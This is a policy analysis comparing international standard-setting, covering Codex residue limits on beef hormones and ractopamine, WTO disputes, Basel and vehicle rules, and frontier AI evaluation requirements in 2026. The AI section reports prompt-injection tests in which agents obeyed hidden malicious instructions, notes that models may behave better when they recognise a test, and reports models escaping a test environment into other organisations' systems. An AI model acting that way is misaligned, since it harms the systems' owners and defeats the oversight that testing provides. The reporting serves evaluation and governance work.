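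At the 1995 session Codex also adopted four principles on the role of science, over European opposition. Under one of them, members that agree on the health question but disagree about other considerations can decline a standard without blocking it. The EU wanted this principle deleted. As with the 1998 vehicle agreement, the right to decline a standard made it easier to adopt limits that the EU would never apply.

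### The WTO case

The United States complained to the WTO in January 1996, and Canada followed later that year. The Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, ruled in January 1998 and gave the EU more freedom than the lower panel had. It held that a national rule need not match the Codex standard, and that choosing a higher level of protection is a right, not an exception to the rules. The complaining country must therefore first make a case against the stricter rule.

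The EU lost anyway, because it had no adequate risk assessment. Its studies covered the cancer risk of hormones in general, not of residues in meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body accepted that a government may consider the risk that farmers will misuse the implants, but the EU had not assessed that risk either. One scientist had estimated that of 110,000 breast cancers among a million women, about one might come from eating treated beef. The judges did not think this single opinion outweighed studies that had found the residues safe.

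The ruling also covered a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, for which Codex had no limit, and the EU lost on that hormone for the same reason. WTO members must therefore justify strict rules even where Codex has no standard, as a WTO representative later told the Codex Alimentarius Commission. The 1995 vote strengthened the American case politically, but the EU would probably have lost anyway.

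The EU kept the ban. In July 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of trade a year and Canada against C$11.3 million. The United States imposed 100 percent tariffs on European products such as Roquefort cheese and truffles. In 2003, after commissioning new studies, the EU banned oestradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally, citing the clause about insufficient evidence for the provisional bans. A second WTO case, on whether the new bans complied with WTO rules, ended in 2008 without a clear answer. In 2009 the EU and the United States reached a settlement under which the EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without hormones and the United States withdrew its tariffs in stages.

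### Ractopamine, 2012

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle gain more muscle and less fat. The EU has banned it and imports of meat from treated animals since 1996, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012). *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reported that some 27 countries allowed residues in domestic or imported meat.

The Codex scientists derived an acceptable daily intake from a test on human volunteers. The highest dose that did not affect the heart was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. They divided this by a safety factor of 50 to get 1.3 and rounded down to 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms a day for a 60 kg person. They estimated that people might take in about half that amount.

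The EU's food safety authority objected that the human test had only six volunteers, one of whom dropped out, and could not support any safe level. The secretary of the Codex panel replied that the European authority had reviewed only the panel's published evaluation, not the original data. That doesn't answer the objection, because the original data come from the same six volunteers. The safety factor of 50 did include an allowance for the small number.

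China was concerned because its own experiments had found higher residues in pigs' lungs, which Chinese people eat and for which Codex had set no limit. The panel replied that people usually eat lung instead of other meat, not in addition to it, and that the estimated intake was still safe. Extracts from the official report (University of Reading, 2011) also record the argument that a standard without China and the EU, which together produced 70 percent of the world's pork, would lack credibility. The American delegate answered that no government would have to permit the drug at home.

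The 2011 session voted not to decide on the limits. A year later Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU, which had condemned the secret ballot in 1995, requested one. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records votes of 92 to 41 for voting in secret, 68 to 64 for holding a vote on adoption, and 69 to 67 for adopting the limits. Seven countries abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. If one supporter had voted against adoption, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

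The ballot was secret, so how each country voted is not fully known. The Council names China, India and Russia among the opponents, and the EU and eight other countries formally recorded reservations. In 2011 the EU had cast 27 votes, one for each member state. If it did so again, it supplied two-fifths of the votes against. The AASV, the American association of pig veterinarians, welcomed the result in its notice *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Standards* as a victory of facts over politics. American officials were also pleased, but said that voting should remain a rare exception.

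Codex adopted ractopamine limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to FAO (2012). American law allows 50 micrograms per kilogram in pork muscle. If the American limit is the weakest and the European ban counts as zero, the Codex limit for pork muscle scores (50 − 10) ÷ (50 − 0), or 0.8, on the position index. That is near the strict end of the scale, but the standard was still a defeat for the EU, the strictest member. The EU wanted no ractopamine in its food, and a limit of any size means that meat from treated animals is acceptable.

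The EU regretted the narrow vote and kept its ban, and so did several other opponents. The EU argued that a standard for everyone needs everyone's acceptance (3tres3, *Statement by the EU on ractopamine*, 2012). No country has challenged the European ractopamine ban at the WTO. In 2012 the EU also opposed a scientific review of zilpaterol, a similar drug, arguing that the EU would block any limit. Codex had the review done, and in 2023 it adopted limits by another vote.

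### Why the European ban neither spread nor fell

The ban survived because it cost the EU little to keep. WTO rules limit retaliation to the value of the trade that the complaining country loses, and $116.8 million a year was small beside the EU's economy. Consumers supported the ban, and lifting it would have exposed European farmers, who had already given up hormones, to cheaper competitors. The rules required a scientific justification, but they could not force the EU to import beef it did not want.

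Europe's hormone ban did not spread, because exporters could serve Europe separately. The California effect depends on one version being cheaper to produce than two. Hormones save money on each animal, so a producer who gives them up everywhere loses money on every animal sold outside Europe. Suppose implants are worth $50 a head and Europe buys two of every hundred cattle. A rancher with 100 cattle would lose $5,000 by dropping implants from the whole herd, but only $100, plus the cost of keeping the meat separate, by dropping them from two animals. American and Canadian exporters chose separate, certified herds, and their governments had no reason to change the law. Any government that copied the ban would also have needed a risk assessment that could withstand a WTO challenge.

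China's ban on ractopamine affected American farms more than Europe's did, because packers ship a pig's feet and organs to China and sell the loin at home. To sell any part of a pig in China, they need the whole animal to be raised without the drug. When Chinese demand for imported pork surged in 2019, JBS USA and Tyson, two of the largest American packers, stopped taking pigs that had eaten ractopamine, although American law still allowed the drug.

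The Codex limits had their effect on Taiwan, a smaller economy with no seat in Codex. Taiwan had banned ractopamine and was under American pressure to admit beef that contained it. Within weeks of the 2012 Codex vote, its legislature cleared the way for imports, and the government set a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram for beef, matching the Codex limit. In 2021 Taiwan also opened its market to pork containing ractopamine.

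## What decided the direction in each case

Taiwan loosened its food rules after Codex set a limit for ractopamine, while French and Japanese banks had to increase their capital after Basel set a minimum. The table compares twelve agreements with the rules in force before them.

| Case and measure | Strictest before | Weakest before | Common rule | Could members be stricter? | What each end did next | Direction |
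|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head restraints, 2008: gap behind the head | 55 mm (US) | No limit | 55 mm | Yes | US kept its limit; others moved towards it | Up |
| Stability control, 2008: skid test | US test | No rule | US test | Yes | US kept it; EU required the technology from 2011 | Up |
| Pedestrian protection, 2008: head injury limit on the hood | EU: 1000 on two-thirds, 2000 on the rest | No rule (US) | 1000 on two-thirds, 1700 on the rest | Yes | EU dropped a tougher phase planned for 2010; US has only proposed a rule | Up from the rules in force, down from the EU's plan |
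| American-made cars in Japan, 2026 | Japan's own tests | US tests, with none for pedestrians | None; Japan accepts US certification | Not for these cars | Neither changed its own rules | Down for the cars admitted |
| Non-rodent drug studies, 1998: months of dosing | 12 (US) | 6 (EU) | 9 | Only as an exception | US came down to 9; EU still accepted 6 | Down |
| Rat cancer study, 2022 | Two years, everywhere | Same | Companies may argue for a waiver | Yes, drug by drug | All moved together | Down |
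| Basel I, 1988: capital ratio (national averages) | 11.9% | 6.8% | 8% | Yes | By 1992 the highest average was 11.5% and the lowest 8.8% | Up |
| Basel II, 2004: capital ratio | 8% on fixed weights | Same | 8% on banks' own risk estimates | Yes | US delayed and narrowed it; Europe moved sooner | Down for most large banks |
| Basel III, 2010: common equity | 2% | Same | 7% with buffer | Yes | US went further and now proposes cuts; EU kept concessions | Up |
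| Codex pesticide limits | Varies by pesticide | Varies | One limit per pesticide and food | Yes, with a justification | Rich countries mostly kept their own; many poorer ones rely on Codex | Mixed |
| Beef hormones, 1995: residue of synthetic hormones in muscle | Ban (EU) | Use allowed (US) | 2 µg/kg | Yes, with a risk assessment | EU kept its ban and paid for it in tariffs; US kept the hormones | No change |
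| Ractopamine, 2012: residue in pork muscle | Ban (EU) | 50 µg/kg (US) | 10 µg/kg | Yes, with a risk assessment | Neither moved | No change at either end, down in Taiwan |

Requirements rose in four cases and fell in four, and the other four were mixed or unchanged. Twelve cases are too few to choose between six explanations, especially as three of the cases come from the same committee, but they are enough to show where an explanation fails.

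### Whether members could stay stricter

In all four cases where requirements rose, members could exceed the common rule without having to justify it. A strict government gives up nothing by agreeing to such a rule, and only the lenient members have to raise their requirements. By contrast, the guideline on dog studies capped what a regulator would normally ask for, and the EU, which asked for the least, did not have to change.

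Basel II is an exception. Members were free to set stricter requirements, but the agreement itself let many large banks hold less capital than before. A shared minimum prevents one government from undercutting the others, but governments can still agree to lower it.

A strict member may also give up its extra requirements voluntarily. Holzinger and Knill, in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, argue that in a common market it usually will. A strict country can't keep out products that meet the floor, so foreign firms have no reason to follow its stricter rule. Its own firms still have to pay for that rule, so the government comes under pressure to drop to the floor, which ends up giving the same result as a uniform rule.

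The analysis covers eight cases, which differ in whether the rule sets a minimum or a uniform level, whether it applies to products or production, and whether governments compete before or after they agree. If they compete first, competition has already raised product standards and lowered production standards when they set the common level. If they agree first, average stringency ends up unchanged.

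This is deduction rather than evidence, and it assumes that every country complies and that negotiators settle on the average of the national rules. The cases in the table fit the second assumption poorly, since the two vehicle rules that rose ended up at the strict end and Basel I near the weak end. The predicted drift does happen, though. For more than twenty years nearly all European Community members applied the Community's car emission limits although they could have gone further. Germany went further only briefly in the 1980s, with the consent of carmakers that were ahead in the technology. The EU's retreat on pedestrian protection also fits. But Germany kept stricter limits for power plants and for lead in petrol, and the United States has held its banks above the Basel minimum since 1991 and is only now proposing to cut some of the additions. The theory doesn't specify how fast the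 drift happens, so a strict member may hold out for decades.

Mutual recognition should produce the fastest fall in stringency, because firms can choose the easiest rule. Japan's acceptance of American cars is too recent to test that. *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, Radaelli's earlier survey of the research, found that hardly anyone had studied what mutual recognition does to national rules. One exception was Susanne Schmidt's work on insurance and road haulage in France and Germany. Both countries changed their policies a good deal, but she found little sign that competition between rules was the reason. The Tesla case went the other way because the prospect of a vote by all EU members at the end of the process let Germany get the system tightened everywhere.

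### Whether the largest market was also the strictest

Stability control fits this explanation well, since the United States was a very large car market and had the only rule. Taiwan fits in reverse, as a small strict country under pressure from a large lenient one. The European delays on bank trading rules also fit in reverse. The American proposal that European regulators were waiting for set no date for the new rules to take effect (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

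Beef hormones are an exception, because the EU had a huge, rich market but its strict rule did not spread. Vogel and Kagan describe a comparison by the political scientist Sebastian Princen that helps to explain why. The EU also threatened to ban fur from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, and that threat changed policy abroad, more in Canada than in the United States. Changing the trapping rules cost exporting countries little relative to the trade at stake, while giving up hormones was expensive. Market size therefore gives a government leverage only when the trade at stake is worth more to exporting countries than compliance costs them.

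Basel I is a partial exception, because the United States and Britain forced the deal without being the strictest members. The two countries could benefit from a common standard without waiting for others to join. Genschel and Plümper, whose work Vogel and Kagan summarise, contrast this with the European Community's failed attempt at a common tax on interest. That tax made sense only if many countries joined, and those that stayed out lost nothing.

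The best statistical evidence that strict markets lead the countries exporting to them to tighten their own standards concerns car exhaust. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, recorded when each of 129 countries first adopted limits tight enough to require a catalytic converter. Only the United States and Japan had such limits in 1976. By 2009, 67 countries did, most of them under no international obligation. She estimated how the chance of adoption between 1980 and 2000 depended on where a country sold its cars, controlling for income, EU membership, foreign aid and other factors.

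The share of a country's car exports that went to markets with limits strongly predicted whether it adopted limits itself. Saikawa's coefficient of 1.79 means that a country selling all its exported cars to such markets had about six times the odds of adopting limits in a given year as a country selling none there. Countries with a weaker position in export markets were also quicker to adopt, which she attributes to firms trying to stand out from their competitors.

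Saikawa's data stop following a country once it adopts limits, so they show that limits spread but not how strict they became. They also don't show who lobbied whom. Her interviews suggest that in China, which adopted European limits in 2000, firms with the technology asked for the limits while purely domestic firms opposed them. China's carmakers exported little at the time, and Saikawa and Urpelainen conclude in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer* that export pressure can't explain the country's choice. They argue that developing countries can use such rules to get foreign investors to bring in better technology.

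Since most of these countries acted without an agreement, strict markets may have caused part of any rise in stringency after an agreement even if there had been no agreement.

### Whether a crisis came first

Basel I followed the Mexican debt crisis and the collapse of Continental Illinois, and Basel III followed the 2008 crash. None of the four cases in which stringency fell followed a disaster in the same field.

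Braithwaite and Drahos (1999), in *Ratcheting Up and Driving Down Global Regulatory Standards*, think this sequence is common. They traced the history of business regulation area by area and interviewed 500 people who had helped to build international rules. Rules on safety, the environment and the soundness of banks had tightened more often than they had loosened. Most other economic rules, such as exchange controls and licensing, had loosened, with intellectual property as the striking exception.

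In one model, campaigners first get a weak framework agreement that disappoints them. Then a disaster alarms the public, governments add real obligations to the framework, and another disaster starts the next round. The Reagan and Thatcher governments let bank capital requirements fall in the early 1980s, then raised them later in the decade after bank failures.

This work's strength is its breadth, but its classifications rest on the researchers' judgment rather than a common measure. A slight tightening counts the same as a large one. People who built lasting regimes are also more likely to recall disasters that led to rules than ones that did not.

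Crises do not explain every case, since the vehicle rules became stricter without one. The effect of a crisis can also fade quickly, as it did with the American capital plan that followed the bank failures of 2023.

### Who drafted the text and who voted

The makeup of the drafting group explains less than critics of industry influence might expect. ICH lowered requirements both when drug companies had an equal vote, as with the shortened dog studies, and when regulators had the final say, as with the relaxed rat study. The evidence for the change was much stronger for the rat study. The Basel Committee wrote both Basel II, which lowered requirements, and Basel III, which raised them.

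Voting rules matter when a strict standard would be expensive for a member that prefers a lenient one. In 1970 the United States adopted car emission limits that called for a 90 percent cut, which required technology that did not yet exist. Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, proposed the same limits in the UNECE. According to Saikawa, France exported few cars to the United States and vetoed the proposal, so Europe settled for milder limits. The standards for head restraints and stability control also had to pass without objections, yet both were set at the strict end. Stability control was already common by then, and no government had to adopt either standard.

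Majority voting removes the veto, but outvoted members may ignore the resulting rules, as the EU did after losing the Codex votes on hormones and ractopamine.

### Whether the rule covers products or the conduct of firms

Researchers generally expect competition to make product rules stricter and production rules looser, but the cases in the table contradict this about as often as they support it. For example, bank capital rules, which govern how firms conduct their business, became stricter twice, while drug testing rules, which determine which products may go on sale, became looser twice.

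No company could have escaped a twelve-month requirement for dog studies by moving, because anyone who wanted to sell a long-term medicine in the United States had to satisfy the FDA. Competition between governments therefore doesn't explain the reduction, which resulted from the negotiation.

Bank capital standards rose partly because a government can bar a bank from its market, much as it can bar a car, and partly because customers care about a bank's capital. Vogel and Kagan describe a study by the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found that governments had their own motive to copy strict capital rules because doing so helped them attract funds. They had no such motive to copy strict rules against money laundering, so the large financial centres had to press for those through international bodies.

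Regulators can sometimes replace a rule about conduct with one about a product. Treaties that told governments to prosecute ships for spilling oil achieved almost nothing. International rules then required tankers to carry equipment that prevents spills. Insurers would not cover a ship without a safety classification, and classification societies would not approve a ship without the equipment. Braithwaite and Drahos, citing Ronald Mitchell's research, report that compliance reached 98 percent.

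Environmental law allows a larger test. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, tracked 17 numerical limits and targets in 24 mostly European countries from 1970 to 2005 and recorded every change as upward or downward. The table totals their counts by type of rule.

| Type of rule | Changes | Upward | Share upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, such as lead in petrol | 569 | 550 | 97% |
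| Production, such as power plant emissions | 253 | 229 | 91% |
| Little effect on trade, such as recycling targets | 96 | 86 | 90% |
| All | 918 | 865 | 94% |

Product rules were tightened more often, as the theory predicts, but production rules also went up nine times out of ten. Most of the few decreases did not really loosen the rules. Sixteen of the 19 product decreases came from a new way of measuring nitrogen oxides in car exhaust. Many of the production decreases came from Mexico and from Eastern European countries that replaced strict limits they had never enforced with realistic ones.

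Holzinger and Sommerer then examined what predicted the upward changes. Their estimates imply that EU members had about 39 percent more upward changes than otherwise similar countries. A country's openness to trade had no detectable effect.

That is good evidence against a general race to the bottom, but weaker evidence that harmonization raised standards. The count ignores the size of each change, and a country's first limit counts as upward however lax it is. EU directives also required members to make some of these changes, so the result partly reflects compliance. Many members might have acted without the directives. Three of the countries limited sulphur in heating oil in 1970, and eight did by 1974, the year before the EU directive. Holzinger and Sommerer acknowledge that their data can't separate the motives for harmonizing.

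The related study *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) covered 40 environmental measures in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. Policies grew much more alike, mainly because of international obligations but also because officials learned from each other. Competition seemed to play no part. Countries can converge on a weak rule, so this similarity doesn't show that policies became stricter. But limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water did become stricter without a binding international standard, where competition theory would have predicted looser ones, and Hungary copied Germany's limits.

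### What the firms wanted

Industry support for a common rule does not predict its direction, because firms supported common rules for different reasons.

Some firms wanted a single rule and cared less about how strict it was, as carmakers did with automated driving and American bankers did in 1984. Holzinger and Sommerer compare such a rule to a cartel, because no competitor can undercut the others by meeting a lower standard, and governments enforce it. Firms with this motive can accept a strict rule, so other forces decide the level. For example, a common study length of twelve months would have spared drug companies duplicate dog studies as well as nine months did.

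Other firms wanted a higher rule because they could already meet it. In the 1980s a large German carmaker proposed to Germany's environment minister that catalytic converters be made compulsory, provided the whole EU required them. DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, which split the industry's opposition. The United States had legislated against those chemicals in 1977, a decade before the Montreal Protocol, the global treaty on them.

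Requirements fell in two cases where companies wanted relief from them, though by less than the companies had asked. Large banks wanted Basel II to let them use their own risk models, and drug companies wanted to skip far more rat studies than regulators thought safe. Timing may explain part of the pattern, because companies can ask for relief more openly in quiet years than after a disaster.

All three groups can truthfully say they support harmonization. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would accept the strictest member's existing rule as the common one, or the common text if one already exists. American banks have had such a text since 2017, and in June 2026 they were still asking for lower requirements.

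## Evaluation requirements for frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Others test for unwanted behavior, such as deceiving users, sabotaging a task or working around restrictions. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

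### Why one model can get different scores

The results of an AI evaluation vary more with the tester than those of a crash test do, because they depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. Testers can give the model better instructions, software tools, extra training or more attempts.

Early in 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, measured how often it could trick an AI agent into obeying malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. The testers then wrote new attacks against the same model, and the best worked 81 percent of the time. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

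The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. A model that succeeds on 5 percent of independent tries has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Testers who stop after 20 failures can't rule out a success rate as high as about 14 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Test results also depend on the access testers have. The public version of a model may refuse to write an attack that it could write easily, so testers measuring its abilities need a version without those refusals. They may also need to read its reasoning, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Building good tools for a new model takes time, so a developer that gives testers three days with the public version could pass a test that it would fail if they had a month with the unrestricted one.

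A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find it, so two governments can adopt the same test and pass mark and still impose very different requirements.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the broadest binding duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

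The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies may follow it or show compliance in another way. Signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code indicates that most evaluations need about 20 business days, and it asks signatories to draw out a model's capabilities at least as well as a malicious user could. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. A first incident report is due within two to fifteen days, with the two-day deadline applying to serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

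Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the Commission confirmed in June, before it had these powers, that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to the company's Mythos model, whose abilities had worried officials in Brussels and Washington.

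### American states

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law doesn't prescribe specific tests. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation but can't stop a release.

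New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The final law requires more than New York did before but less than its legislature voted for, much like the EU's pedestrian rules after the EU dropped their second phase. Illinois has since enacted a law too. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

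### The federal government

No U.S. federal statute requires anyone to test a frontier model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary system that covers only the ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. By its own terms, the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

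President Trump rejected an earlier draft of the executive order hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. That draft allowed up to 90 days for review, while some companies had wanted 14.

The White House finalised its testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret five weeks later. Secrecy has some justification, because developers could train for a published cyber benchmark and attackers could use it to choose a model, but it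 also prevents outsiders from judging how strict the threshold is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both writes the standard and judges models against it, and proposes that federally funded research centres check the NSA's work.

The order also leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, or that 30 days may be too short to find a risk. Still, the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Commerce Department's centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards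 for Super Intelligence. In November its officials were asked to also report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The government can nevertheless block a model. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos and Fable, or transfer them within the country, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Anthropic understood this as a ban on access by any foreign national and shut the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems. Yet only days earlier, agencies in the same department had tested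 Fable and approved it for launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

Passing a voluntary test therefore gave the company no protection. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why any developer would cooperate if the government acted on tests the developer thought were inaccurate.

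In September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed a broader, two-page accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. The controls should cover biological and chemical as well as cyber risks, and should stop models from entering systems without permission. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

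### Whether federal law should override the states

The Trump administration wants one national standard. An order of December 2025 directed agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national framework, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

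Two drafts in Congress would add federal requirements for AI developers while weakening state ones. A bipartisan House draft from June would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither draft has become law, and whether either would raise stringency depends on what states would have required had they remained free to act.

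### Britain and China

Britain has no statute that requires frontier developers to submit models for testing. Its AI Security Institute, a government body with one of the largest teams of evaluators in the world, tests models before and after release under agreements with the developers. It publishes many of its results, but it can't compel access or block a release.

China requires more before launch, but it tests mainly for content risks. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The technical standard behind the assessment lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as undermining state power, discrimination and infringement of personal rights. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90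 percent of the answers must be acceptable, a rare example of a published numerical pass mark. The standard barely covers cyberattacks or loss of control, which China addresses mainly in non-binding guidance. The measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

| | Who must comply | Main risks | Who tests | Reports | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Developer and, under the code, outside evaluators; the Commission may test too | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Commission can restrict or recall |
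| California | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Developer | Public report at release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Developer | Incidents within 72 hours | None |
| US federal | Nobody; developers volunteer | Cyberattacks | Government | Not public | None in the order, but export controls can |
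| Britain | Nobody; developers volunteer | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | Government institute | By agreement | None |
| China | Providers of public services | Mostly content | Provider or an outside assessor | Assessment before launch | Authorities can withhold registration or suspend a service |

These rules share too few scales to be combined into a position index. The EU is strictest on most of the risks covered by frontier AI laws, though it leaves most of the testing to developers. The American and British governments do more testing themselves, on models that companies voluntarily submit.

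### Testing together

Ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, Britain and the United States, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The network compares testing methods, mostly by having several institutes test the same model, and writes no binding rules.

- For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on how often it made up answers about a text in front of it, and on several languages. This was a pilot to find problems of method.
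- In the second exercise Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, from English to Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language. The testers also compared human judgments of the answers with those of an AI model acting as judge, and the judge's reliability varied too.
- The third covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and not on ranking the models. Their report lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them.

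The clearest disagreement between testers came from a separate exercise in December 2024, when the American and British institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. On the American institute's 40 public cyber challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best earlier model 35 percent. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36 percent and the best earlier model 46 percent. The institutes used different tasks and different software around the model, so both results could be correct. But a rule restricting any model that outscored earlier ones would have applied to o1 under the American tests but not the British ones.

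In late 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its work, since countries have to agree on how to measure before they can agree on a limit. Two countries can't compare pass marks if their tests rank models in opposite orders.

Companies also coordinate with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance on evaluations and shares information about threats. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they would set themselves. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

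Formal standards for evaluating frontier AI are still incomplete. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI but not how to test whether a model can help make a weapon. The European standards bodies are writing standards to support the AI Act, and the code of practice serves in their place until those standards cover frontier models.

### Who asks for common rules

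Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI systems can build their successors, and measures to slow the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

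Amodei's argument combines the two expectations that Vogel and others have tested on earlier industries. He agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he also describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a safety practice, attracts recruits and customers because of it, and so pushes rivals to copy it. That mechanism resembles the California effect, with job candidates in place of a strict market. Amodei thinks it is strong, but he also wants legislation, which suggests that he doesn't consider it sufficient. Much of his evidence is what he has seen at his own company.

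Anthropic already applies some of the proposal to itself. It works with embedded evaluators and, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, follows a 14-day version of the speed limit. Parekh describes the plan as a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter rules, unlike the drafts in Congress that override state law.

David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He thinks big AI companies want rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't. In October he attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat every model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The EU already uses the 10²⁵ threshold.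 As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number will cover more and more companies, so this criticism has force whatever Anthropic's motives. But it supports adjusting the threshold over time and is only a weak argument against testing the largest developers.

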